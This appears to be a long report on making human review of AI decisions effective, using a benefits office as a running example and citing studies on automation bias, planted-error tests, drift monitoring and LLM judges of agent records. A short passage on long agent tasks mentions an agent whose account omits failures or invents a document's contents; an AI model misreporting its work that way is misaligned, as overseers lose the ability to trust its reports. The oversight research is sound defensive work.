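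A system that declines to answer when it is uncertain also divides the work by risk. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes one for prostate scans. Users can also override it and send a scan to a radiologist, for instance when the image quality is poor. Errors should be more common among the scans that people see, so reviewers have more opportunities to help.

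### What the reviewer sees first

People who see the machine's answer tend to use it as their starting point. Cognitive forcing tries to prevent this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) provided the best-known early evidence that it can work. The study analysed results from 199 online workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

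Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others worked with one of three forcing designs: they made a choice before seeing the suggestion and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. When the suggestion was wrong, people who saw it at once picked the AI's ingredient 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. In the forcing groups, those figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

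Forcing didn't raise overall accuracy, which was 56% without it and 57% with it. These averages imply that when the AI was right, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. If that rough estimate is correct, forcing added 19 points on wrong suggestions but lost five on right ones, so it would raise overall accuracy only where the machine errs more than about a fifth of the time. The benefits system errs far less often, even on refusals. The office might still want forcing for refusals because wrongful ones do so much harm, but it should expect some resistance, since participants liked the designs less when they prevented overreliance better.

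Deciding first also helped trainee teachers resist misleading advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Dong Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 of them at a Chinese university to judge classroom scenarios before seeing an AI recommendation, after seeing one, or with no AI. In one scenario, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work, and the misleading recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement. Participants chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. When the advice was misleading, the odds of getting both right were 1.9 times as high for those who judged first. When it was sound, the odds were 0.82 times as high, with a plausible range of 0.60 to 1.13, so judging first may or may not have lowered them. Half of the recommendations were misleading, which makes judging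 first look more useful than it would be with a reliable system.

#### The Marburg trial

Schlicker and colleagues tested whether deciding first helps people cope with a failing machine. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors, though the published report calls them all physicians. All had read that the AI was 96% accurate in validation. In the trial it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the picture of each sound also didn't match the audio, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

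Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

In the first block, participants scored 81% with an AI that was right 90% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. To score that low, they must have gone against the AI on between a tenth and a fifth of the sounds it classified correctly. In the later blocks they beat the AI but did worse than the decide-first group had done before seeing its answers, and by the last block they averaged 58%. The review therefore failed the first criterion while the AI worked well and the second after the AI became less accurate.

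Deciding first gave no overall benefit. In the last block, people who decided first scored 52% and people who saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The margin of error on that 13-point gap is about 14 percentage points either way, so it is weak evidence that deciding first does harm. But a large benefit should have shown up in that block, because every answer from the AI was wrong.

Only six of the 48 participants reported the decline unprompted, and 18 reported it when asked whether the system had changed. The decide-first group became less confident in their first answers as the trial went on, although those answers did not become significantly less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI because they had read that it was 96% accurate. A caseworker who keeps hearing that the system is 98% accurate might react the same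 way when it starts to fail.

The trial was small, and the AI's reliability fell much faster than it would in most real systems. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so it is hard to separate the effect of the failing AI from practice or tiredness. Students made up more than a third of the sample, but adjusting for work experience did not change the conclusions.

#### Why the results differ

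Other trials have also found no benefit from forcing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of diagnosis, clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when they saw an AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. The difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second.

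The studies probably disagree partly because the quality of the advice differed. Someone who has already committed to an answer is less likely to change it, which helps when the advice is bad and hurts when it is good. The advice was misleading half the time in Yan's study and wrong a quarter of the time in Buçinca's, whereas the AI in *From Tool to Teammate* scored 87% by itself. The Marburg trial doesn't fit this explanation, since deciding first should have helped most in its later blocks. An office that wants to try forcing should test it on its own refusals and measure both the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

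In a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi's group tried giving physicians evidence about each answer. The trial again used six written cases, with deliberate errors in three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. A randomly chosen group of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The second was a traffic light showing three language models' average confidence in that particular recommendation. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red when this average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange when it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

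Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested the two cues together, so we can't tell which one helped. Only the light could have pointed to the wrong recommendations, because the accuracy figure was the same for every case. If the light was responsible, the physicians benefited from a good alert and may not have become more critical in general. Language models may also find planted errors easier to spot than the mistakes they tend to make themselves, and one of the three models was GPT-5.1. An office copying this design should test it on errors its own system has made.

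#### Keeping the answers separate

Reviewers can also help without seeing the machine's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers to 122 difficult questions did 17.4 points better on those the model got right, but did not clearly improve on those it got wrong. The researchers did not find this imbalance when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. A caseworker could likewise answer "What monthly income does this payslip show?" before learning that the system refused the claim, and a program would then compare her figure with the system's. Answering this question takes less time than a full review, but it can only expose errors in the part of the claim it covers.

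In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and the AI decide separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers tested this by recombining more than 41,000 existing human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. On all ten, the procedure beat the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person decides, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

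The procedure was more accurate overall than giving people advice, mainly because it made better use of correct AI answers. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The overall gain depended on the AI being right 77% of the time.

This pattern arises because the machine's answer changes only if two people disagree with it. Suppose an unaided person has a chance *q* of correctly deciding a case that the machine got wrong, and a chance *r* of wrongly deciding a case that the machine got right. If the two people's mistakes are independent, the catch rate is *q*² and the false rejection rate is *r*².

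Suppose unaided caseworkers decide two-thirds of the wrongly refused cases correctly and make mistakes on 5% of the correctly refused ones. The procedure would correct about 53 of the 120 wrong refusals and overturn only two or three of the 920 correct ones. It would therefore catch slightly more than 40% of the errors and stay far below the limit for false rejections. However, the first caseworker would have to decide all 1,040 refused cases from scratch, which takes 173 hours even at ten minutes each, and the second would have about 126 ties to break. About 40 wrong refusals would never reach the second caseworker because the first had made the same mistake as the system.

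The tie-breaker's skill matters. In the recombined data, the weakest third of decision-makers gained 17 points over ordinary AI advice when a member of the strongest third broke their ties. Since most claims need no tie-breaker, an office could reserve its most experienced staff for this job. Countersigning is different because the senior colleague sees the first caseworker's signature as well as the system's answer. In Skitka's research, two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone.

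### Time and authority

A reviewer who finds an error also needs to be able to act on it. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The system must give the reviewer a means to intervene, and she must have the information to evaluate its decisions, the freedom to override them, and intentions that fit the role. A commentary summarised in the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* has a similar list that also includes time to assess the outputs.

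Reviewers need enough time to check each decision, and this is the easiest condition to remove by accident. If a benefits office gives its caseworkers 87 hours a month to review refusals, they can spend five minutes on each one or ten minutes on half of them. If five minutes is too short to open the payslip and work out the income, caseworkers who review every refusal will sign all 1,040 and correct very few. Reviewing half leaves the rest unread, but the office knows which ones were skipped and can select the refusals with the weakest evidence for review. The office should work out how long a proper check takes before deciding how many claims to review.

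Formal authority to override an automated decision may also have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the category, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, employees were supposed to review the notices, but targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

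Reviewers may use their authority to serve their employer instead of the person affected. EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow fairer recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias than unfair ones from a system that was not, and they put the company's interests ahead of fairness. If a benefits office praises staff for saving money, they will probably look harder for wrongful payments than for wrongful refusals.

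*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* suggests specifying who reviews a decision, when they do it, what information they have, what they may reverse and how they record it. For the office, the most useful rule may be that a caseworker can stop a refusal letter without a manager's permission. A manager could still review the override afterwards, but should also review a sample of cases where the caseworker agreed with the machine, or staff will learn that only disagreement attracts attention.

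### Long tasks done by agents

Reviewing becomes harder when an AI agent does a whole job instead of making one decision. Suppose an agent handles a claim in 40 steps, which include requesting documents, reading them, contacting an employer, calculating the income and writing the letter. If each step is right 99.5% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, about 18% of claims will be wrong. The formula then allows a much higher false rejection rate, but the catch rate may be very low because the mistake is hard to find in the middle of a long record.

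Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents routinely require users to do their own work while also judging whether each action is safe, following the agent's plan and anticipating its consequences. The agent produces reasoning, tool results and intermediate files faster than users can read them, and its account of the work may leave out a failure. For example, a user who reads only the final letter won't learn that the agent invented the contents of a document it couldn't open.

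Weak review could also make later systems worse. If a developer uses approvals as evidence of good performance, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim. This is a proposed mechanism. A developer could interrupt it by checking a sample of approvals against what the agent did.

Their main claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer," is stronger. They support it with Bainbridge's argument about fading skills and with newer findings that people who use AI extensively think less critically and lose practice. Much of this evidence concerns using AI for writing or diagnosis, so it doesn't show directly that overseeing agents has the same effect. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers who oversaw agents at work, but 12 of them worked for one company and most of the tasks were small. Dissanayake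 and colleagues also studied short tasks, in which programmers often ran checks that couldn't expose the defect. Researchers know much less about supervising an agent for days.

Mitchell and colleagues question whether people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions while a long plan is under way. They agree that better tools can help, but argue that tools can't fix exhausting shifts or make up for a reviewer's lack of the necessary skill.

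Several proposed remedies, such as Anthropic's automated check and Zhong's end-of-job review, direct the reviewer's attention to a few important points. For high-stakes approvals, the agent's interface can prompt the reviewer to state the assumption behind her approval. For very long tasks, several people can review in shifts.

At the benefits office, the agent should stop for review once it has calculated the claimant's income, because every later step depends on that figure. A caseworker could compare it with the payslips in a few minutes. If she first sees the claim when the letter is ready, she would have to reconstruct the calculation from the agent's record to check it, and she is more likely to just read the letter and sign it. Mitchell and colleagues present their remedies as a list to combine and test, and have not shown how much any of them increases the share of agents' errors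 that reviewers catch.

### Whether to drop the review

Some reviews will do more harm than good even under good conditions, and an office has to consider stopping them. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The benefits office is in the second situation because its system errs less often than its caseworkers. Berger, Analytis and colleagues note that people tend to decide better with AI advice than alone, so human review with AI often meets the second of Schlicker's criteria but fails the first.

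Review also takes time that the office could spend on appeals or on fixing the system. Although EDPS favours human oversight, it warns that organisations may put off testing and improving a defective system because they expect staff to catch its mistakes. On this view, an ineffective reviewer is worse than no reviewer, because her signature makes the decision look safe.

Defenders of review can answer that most experiments gave people little chance to become good at it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same 370 results, grouped into 74 studies. Participants typically had one session of about 30 cases, and only ten studies gave them feedback on which answers were right.

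When people had both feedback and explanations from the AI, they and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations, although the plausible range includes zero. When people had explanations without feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31, and that range excludes zero. None of the studies directly compared people with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Still, feedback is easy to try. The office could tell caseworkers within a few days how each audited claim turned out, then measure their catch and false rejection rates again before deciding to end the review.

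Another argument for human review is that it protects the office if the system breaks. Marburg's participants did beat the AI once its reliability had fallen, even though few of them noticed the fall. But review can add errors while the system is working normally. Suppose caseworkers catch 40% of errors and wrongly overturn 2% of correct decisions. In an ordinary month, when the system makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, they correct 80 errors and introduce 196, a net increase of 116. If a fault raises the error rate to 10%, they correct 400 and introduce 180, a net reduction of 220. The review would reduce errors over time only if the system were faulty in more than about a third of months. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual doctors to detect such faults, because they can monitor many cases at once.

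The strongest reasons for keeping a person involved don't depend on average accuracy. Someone has to answer for a decision, and a claimant needs a person who can reconsider and correct it. The law may also require human oversight. A good appeals process can meet some of these needs, but only after the refusal has stopped the money. EDPS raises the same concern about reviewing only a sample of decisions, because this finds errors after they have taken effect, and people outside the sample may never learn that their decision was wrong.

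The benefits office can reasonably treat approvals and refusals differently. A full review of approvals takes 1,493 hours a month to correct 32 errors, and a few mistaken overrides could cancel out that gain. Reviewing a random sample of 300 approvals takes 50 hours, and the sample would normally contain about three errors. If a fault raised the error rate among approvals to 10%, the sample would contain about 30. The office should keep reviewing refusals before the letters go out and try to improve the catch rate.

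## Testing reviewers with planted errors and watching for drift

The benefits office has to keep measuring its catch rate in order to improve it. It can re-decide a sample of old claims, but this takes weeks and shows how people worked some time ago. A quicker method is to mix planted errors (outputs known to be wrong) into the caseworkers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, because screeners spend all day looking for things that rarely appear.

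### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with letters on a screen, road hazards, skin lesions and mammograms.

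Radiologists show a similar pattern in their ordinary work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into a hospital's screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. They knew by then that they were in a study, which may have made them try harder. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six, so all 15 were detectable.

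How often each kind of target appears also matters. In a smartphone game about airport scanning, players looked for 78 forbidden items, 30 of which turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted 27% of those rare items and 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. At the benefits office, caseworkers may see enough misread payslips to recognise them, but a forged tenancy agreement might turn up once a year.

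Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence before reporting one, but they did not become consistently worse at telling targets from other things. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in how much evidence people wanted, so the true shift may be smaller than the average. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people at intervals whether they were thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, wandering attention accounted for most of the increase in misses.

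A remedy's side effects depend on which explanation is right. If caseworkers miss errors because they demand strong evidence before overturning a decision, making errors seem more common will lead them to overturn more correct decisions as well as more wrong ones. If they miss errors because their minds wander, a remedy that brings their attention back to the file could help them catch more errors without overturning more correct decisions.

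Simply slowing people down has worked poorly. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several attempts that did not remove the low-prevalence effect, including making people wait before answering, showing half of the display at a time, and pointing out areas they had not yet looked at.

### Threat image projection

Many airports use threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the machine immediately displays a message that it was a test. The projected threats make targets more common and give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. They also provide a score for each screener. Under European Union rules, many airports require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and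 pass a test before returning to work.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the projected threats, but they may not do as well with real ones. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images, they judged about a third of the airport's images unrealistic in some way. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. The screeners found such flaws in 65% of images of loose items in trays, compared with 8% of images of bags. A screener who learns to spot fakes could score well without getting better at finding real weapons.

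There is little public evidence on whether projection helps screeners find real threats. Becker and colleagues cite a study in which detection was higher at airports that had adopted the system than at others, but the airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified.

In their own experiments, which provide a cleaner test, people searched for a T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. People got better at finding the Ts in 250 ordinary displays when 50 test displays were added, each containing a T and followed by feedback. In a second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When all the test displays contained the same letter, they got better at finding only that letter. Eye tracking in a third experiment may explain this result. People looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had met most often in the tests, and they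 did not examine more of the display overall. An office that plants only misread payslips may therefore improve only its review of payslips.

Tests can also make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) told participants that they would add test images to a simulated screening task. The added images raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their more realistic experiment, participants found more targets than under the usual system of two readers per image, but they also made more false reports, and they were about as good at telling images with a target from those without. Becker's participants found more letters without making more false reports. However, a T is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas a caseworker often has to judge whether a puzzling payslip is wrong.

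### A procedure for planting errors

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, proposes a similar test for people who approve the actions of AI agents in banks. The bank would periodically insert a harmless but wrong action, intercept it if the reviewer approved it, and record how often reviewers caught these errors. The test has no results yet. A benefits office could run such a test as follows.

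1. Build the planted errors from real ones, such as refusals that a caseworker signed and an appeal later overturned, with the names and dates changed. Some of Evans's test mammograms were scans that a radiologist had originally passed as clear, which is good evidence that people do miss such cases. A collection made this way still leaves out any kind of error that nobody has ever noticed.

2. Include omissions, such as a decision that ignores a second child, or a forged document that the system did not flag. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors, so people can find them when they check.

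3. Add some correct decisions that an experienced colleague has verified. Without these, a caseworker who overturned everything would get a perfect score.

4. Scatter the test files at random times. Beforehand, ask a few staff to pick them out from real files. If they can do so from the formatting or the names, the files need more work.

5. Make sure that a test file can't affect anyone. Evans's team gave the test patients fictitious names and kept the cases out of the official records. The office has to stop the letter if a caseworker signs a planted refusal, and it also has to stop her from phoning a real employer about an invented claimant.

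6. Tell staff that tests take place and what the office will do with the results, but not when a test is coming.

7. Show each caseworker the result promptly, especially when she has missed an error. In Becker's last experiment, people who got no feedback improved only on the letter that appeared often in the tests. With feedback, they seemed to improve slightly on the rarer letter too.

The office should give less feedback on ordinary files than on planted errors. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback on every item, probably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. Feedback on planted errors instead shows reviewers that there was an error to catch. When audits find nearly all real decisions correct, the office might send the results in a monthly summary rather than a message about each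 file. Summaries did not have the same effect in the meta-analysis, but the evidence on them came from a single publication.

### What 45 out of 60 tells the office

Suppose the office uses the strict alert threshold and plants 60 errors in a month among the files that carry alerts. Caseworkers catch 45 of them, or 75%. A 95% interval for a rate like this is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

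where *p* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of planted errors and *z* is 1.96. For 45 out of 60 it runs from about 63% to 84%.

The system makes 200 real errors a month, and the alert program flags 120 of them. At a catch rate of 75%, caseworkers correct 90 of those and miss 30. The other 80 never get an alert, so 110 wrong decisions remain. Given the interval around the catch rate, that number could be from about 99 to 125. The office had assumed a catch rate of 85% when it compared the thresholds. At 75%, the strict threshold still corrects more errors than the loose one, unless the catch rate under the loose one would be above 56%.

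Caseworkers correct 90 errors, but they also overturn some correct decisions. Suppose the office had also inserted 60 correct decisions with alerts, and caseworkers overturned six of them. At that rate they would wrongly overturn about 20 of the 196 correct decisions that get alerts each month, and 130 wrong decisions would leave the office, which is still much better than 200. The office can check the figure by having a second person review each month's real overrides, which would number about 110 at these rates.

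Small changes in the score may be due to chance. If caseworkers caught 38 of 60 planted errors the next month, the rate would have dropped by 12 percentage points, but the margin of error on that drop is about 16 points either way. Halving that margin takes about four times as many planted errors.

Scores for individuals are even less reliable. If ten caseworkers share the 60 planted errors, each gets six. A caseworker who catches 75% of errors on average would have about a one in six chance of catching three or fewer, so in most months at least one competent caseworker would appear to be failing. The office could combine a year of results before judging anyone. Until then, it can use each missed error to show the caseworker what she overlooked.

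This matters for morale as well as for statistics. Becker and colleagues cite a report that baggage screeners found their work more engaging with projected threats. A caseworker whose job depends on six files a month could reasonably feel differently. If she starts searching for the test instead of reading the claim, she becomes less useful and the office's measurement becomes less accurate. Reviewing 60 planted errors and 60 correct files also takes about 20 hours a month, while real claimants wait.

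The planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, in which case the catch rate for real errors is below 75%. Planting errors also changes the catch rate being measured. Sixty of them raise the share of flagged decisions that are wrong from 38% to 48%, so caseworkers have more reason to expect an error during a month of testing than after it. Evans and colleagues avoided most of this problem by adding their cases slowly, which raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

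#### The files without alerts

The office can't apply the 75% figure to files without alerts. Caseworkers may never open these files, and fewer than one in a hundred of the decisions in them is wrong, so the low-prevalence effect should be much stronger there. Planting a few errors among them would show whether anyone checks them, but not how many real errors they contain, because the office chose how many to plant.

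The office needs random audits to estimate how many errors the alert program misses. In these audits, experienced staff decide a sample of unflagged claims afresh. Each month 9,684 decisions get no alert, and 80 of them are wrong. A sample of 500 would contain only about four errors and take 83 hours to check. If the office found four, the number among all the unflagged decisions could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to about 200. One month's audit could therefore reveal a disastrous rise in errors but not a moderate change. Over a year, 6,000 audited files would contain about 50 errors, enough to make a useful estimate and learn which kinds of error the program misses. The office can then add those errors to its collection of errors to plant.

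### Watching the whole system

Few participants in the Marburg trial noticed that their AI had become unreliable, and a caseworker is even less likely to notice a gradual decline. Suppose the system's error rate doubles and the alert program still flags 60% of errors. Each of ten caseworkers would then have about 24 wrong decisions among her flagged files each month instead of 12. She would not catch them all, and she might attribute the increase she did see to bad luck. Across the office, monthly corrections would rise from 90 to 180, an increase too large to attribute to chance.

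The number of corrections is hard to interpret by itself because it depends on the caseworkers as well as the system. Planted errors help to separate the two:

| Real errors corrected | Catch rate on planted errors | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Steady | The system is making more errors |
| Falling | Steady | The system is making fewer errors |
| Falling | Falling | Caseworkers are checking less well |
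| Steady | Falling | The system is making more errors and caseworkers are missing more of them |

The last row shows the most dangerous case, because a manager who looked only at corrections would see nothing unusual. The office can estimate the number of real errors in the flagged files by dividing the number corrected by the catch rate. If reviewers corrected 90 errors, a catch rate of 75% implies 120 real errors, while a rate of 50% implies 180. The estimate assumes that real and planted errors are equally hard to find and that the alert program has not changed.

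Hsu and colleagues also recommend recording how long reviewers take to approve an action and how often they edit or reject one. If the records show that reviewers approve almost everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as working without approval for each action, even if its settings require approval. Approval times could give the office an early warning, since a drop in the median from ten minutes to two suggests that reviewers have stopped opening the documents. Approval times would be useless as a target, because reviewers can leave a file open without reading it.

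#### Changes in the claims

A system can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. For example, if a large employer's new payroll software prints the total for the year above the monthly figure on payslips, the system may misread hundreds of incomes. Doraiswamy and Benioff (2025) make a similar point in *AI Is Revolutionizing Health Care. But It Can’t Replace Your Doctor* about medical AI, which can perform differently in different groups of patients even after a regulator has cleared it.

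The office can look for such changes before it knows whether they have caused errors. Each month it could compare the types of document, the share of missing fields, the system's confidence scores and the refusal rate with earlier months. The system normally refuses 1,040 claims in 10,000, and with only chance variation the number would fall between about 980 and 1,100 in most months. If it refused 1,200, the cause could be a fault, a new rule or a rise in claims that really don't qualify. The office should then audit a sample of refusals straight away, starting with whichever type of claim has grown most. Overall totals can hide a problem in a small group, so the office should make the same comparison for groups such as casual workers.

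#### Checks after an update

Hsu and colleagues hold that after a model change that could alter an agent's behaviour, earlier evidence of the agent's reliability no longer counts until someone tests it again. A benefits office can test an update with little work by running the old and new versions on the same claims and reviewing only those where the results differ.

Suppose the versions disagree on 150 of last month's 10,000 claims. Experienced staff can decide those 150 in about 25 hours. Since each claim is either approved or refused, exactly one version is right each time. If the new version is right on 90 and the old one on 60, the update reduces the total by 30 errors, and staff can work this out without checking the other 9,850 claims. The update also introduces 60 new errors, which still need attention. If most of them are refusals of people with handwritten payslips, the office might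 reject the update even though it makes fewer errors overall.

Alerts, confidence scores and the catch rate also need testing again, because the new version's mistakes may look different. If the supplier can change the model without notice, the office can run a fixed set of old claims every week and investigate when any answer changes.

### Automated checkers

Another program can check every decision, which no group of caseworkers has time to do, but it needs testing with planted errors too. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with simulated patient files and asked six language models to judge the records. The errors included tenfold overdoses, orders for the wrong patient and skipped laboratory checks. When the models saw only an agent's final answer, they could not tell faulty records from correct ones,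 and they flagged more than half of the correct ones. When they also saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the data it had retrieved, they flagged 84% of the faulty records and 6% of the correct ones.

Adding more checkers of the same kind helped little, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. A majority vote of all six caught 87% of the errors. A simpler program that applied fixed rules caught 71% alone, but combining it with the vote caught 97%, because the two methods often missed different errors. The vote caught every wrong medical code and the rules caught none, but the rules caught 70% of misreported values and the vote only 35%. The correct records in the study had all passed the rule-based program beforehand, so the results can't show how many correct records it would reject elsewhere.

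Language models are particularly bad at noticing what is missing. Fox and colleagues tested them on notes of medical consultations, using pairs in which one note was complete and the other lacked a single fact. Eight ways of using a model as a judge gave the incomplete note a lower score only 50% to 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. For added or altered facts, the range was 79% to 94%. Rewording the instructions did not solve the problem. The models did better when they listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the most sensitive version still found only 37% of the incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

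These differences become much larger in practice because errors are rare. Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges in Ghafouri's study, caught 85% of the errors and raised false alarms on 3% of the correct records. At those rates, a checker reading the office's 9,684 unflagged decisions would find 68 of the 80 errors and raise 288 false alarms, so about one warning in five would be real. Caseworkers could check all 356 warnings in about 60 hours. If the only aim is to find errors, that is a far better use of their time than a random audit. If all 80 errors were omissions and the checker performed like Fox's best method, it would find about 30 and raise almost 600 false alarms, so only one warning in 21 would be real.

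Even the first calculation is probably optimistic. The 80 errors are errors that the office's alert program has already missed, so they may be harder to detect than planted ones. The office still needs random audits because they can reveal errors that every checker misses. To catch omissions, the office could have a program list every source of income and every household member in the claimant's documents, then check that the decision accounts for each one.

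### Keeping the skill to check

A reviewer can pay attention and still miss an error because she no longer knows the work well enough to recognise it. Bainbridge suspected in 1983 that this happened to plant operators, and a 2025 study of colonoscopy describes a more recent example. According to Doraiswamy and Benioff, gastroenterologists in Europe found more polyps while using an AI system that pointed them out. When they went back to working without it, they found fewer precancerous polyps than before they first used it.

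The researchers suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and were less focused without it, but the result has other possible explanations. The two sets of examinations took place at different times, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could also have lowered the number of polyps found. Even if the AI was responsible, a loss of focus is different from a loss of skill. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen because the AI usually marks things there might recover after a few days without it, but one who has forgotten what a flat polyp looks like would need retraining.

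Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly practise unaided, which would also show the benefits office whether its staff are losing skill. If each of ten caseworkers decided ten claims a month without seeing the system's answer, the practice would take about 17 hours in total. A senior colleague would settle the cases where the caseworker and the system disagreed. At the caseworkers' usual 5% error rate, a month's practice would contain about five mistakes, too few to reveal a trend. A year of practice would contain about 60, enough to tell a 5% error rate from one that had risen to 8%.

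The practice claims should include difficult ones, since a caseworker who decides only simple claims by hand will not keep the skills she needs to catch the system's errors. New staff need more practice because they are still learning those skills. The office could have them decide claims by hand for their first few months and let them review the system's decisions only once their own are reliable.

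## Keeping a useful system in use after people have seen it fail

Caseworkers stay able to catch the system's errors by deciding a few claims by hand, but deciding all of them by hand after one bad mistake usually leads to more errors. If one of ten caseworkers stops using the system, she decides 1,000 claims a month herself and gets about 50 wrong, while the system would have got about 20 wrong. Giving up on a system after seeing it make a mistake is called algorithm aversion, and the best-known evidence on it comes from experiments in which people chose between their own forecasts and a model's.

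### The 2015 experiments

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people in a university laboratory to forecast how successful business students had been compared with their classmates. Participants had eight facts about each student, such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model used the same facts. Before making ten forecasts, participants had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would count for all ten. They would earn $1 for each counted forecast that came within five percentiles of the truth.

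One group made this choice without having seen any forecasts. The others first went through 15 practice students. After each one they learned the true result and saw their own forecast, the model's, or both. Another experiment used the same design with 1,036 people online, who forecast how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers. Collins, in *An example data analysis*, and *Reproducing the original findings* give the numbers who chose the model:

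| Forecasts seen beforehand | Students | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
| The model's | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

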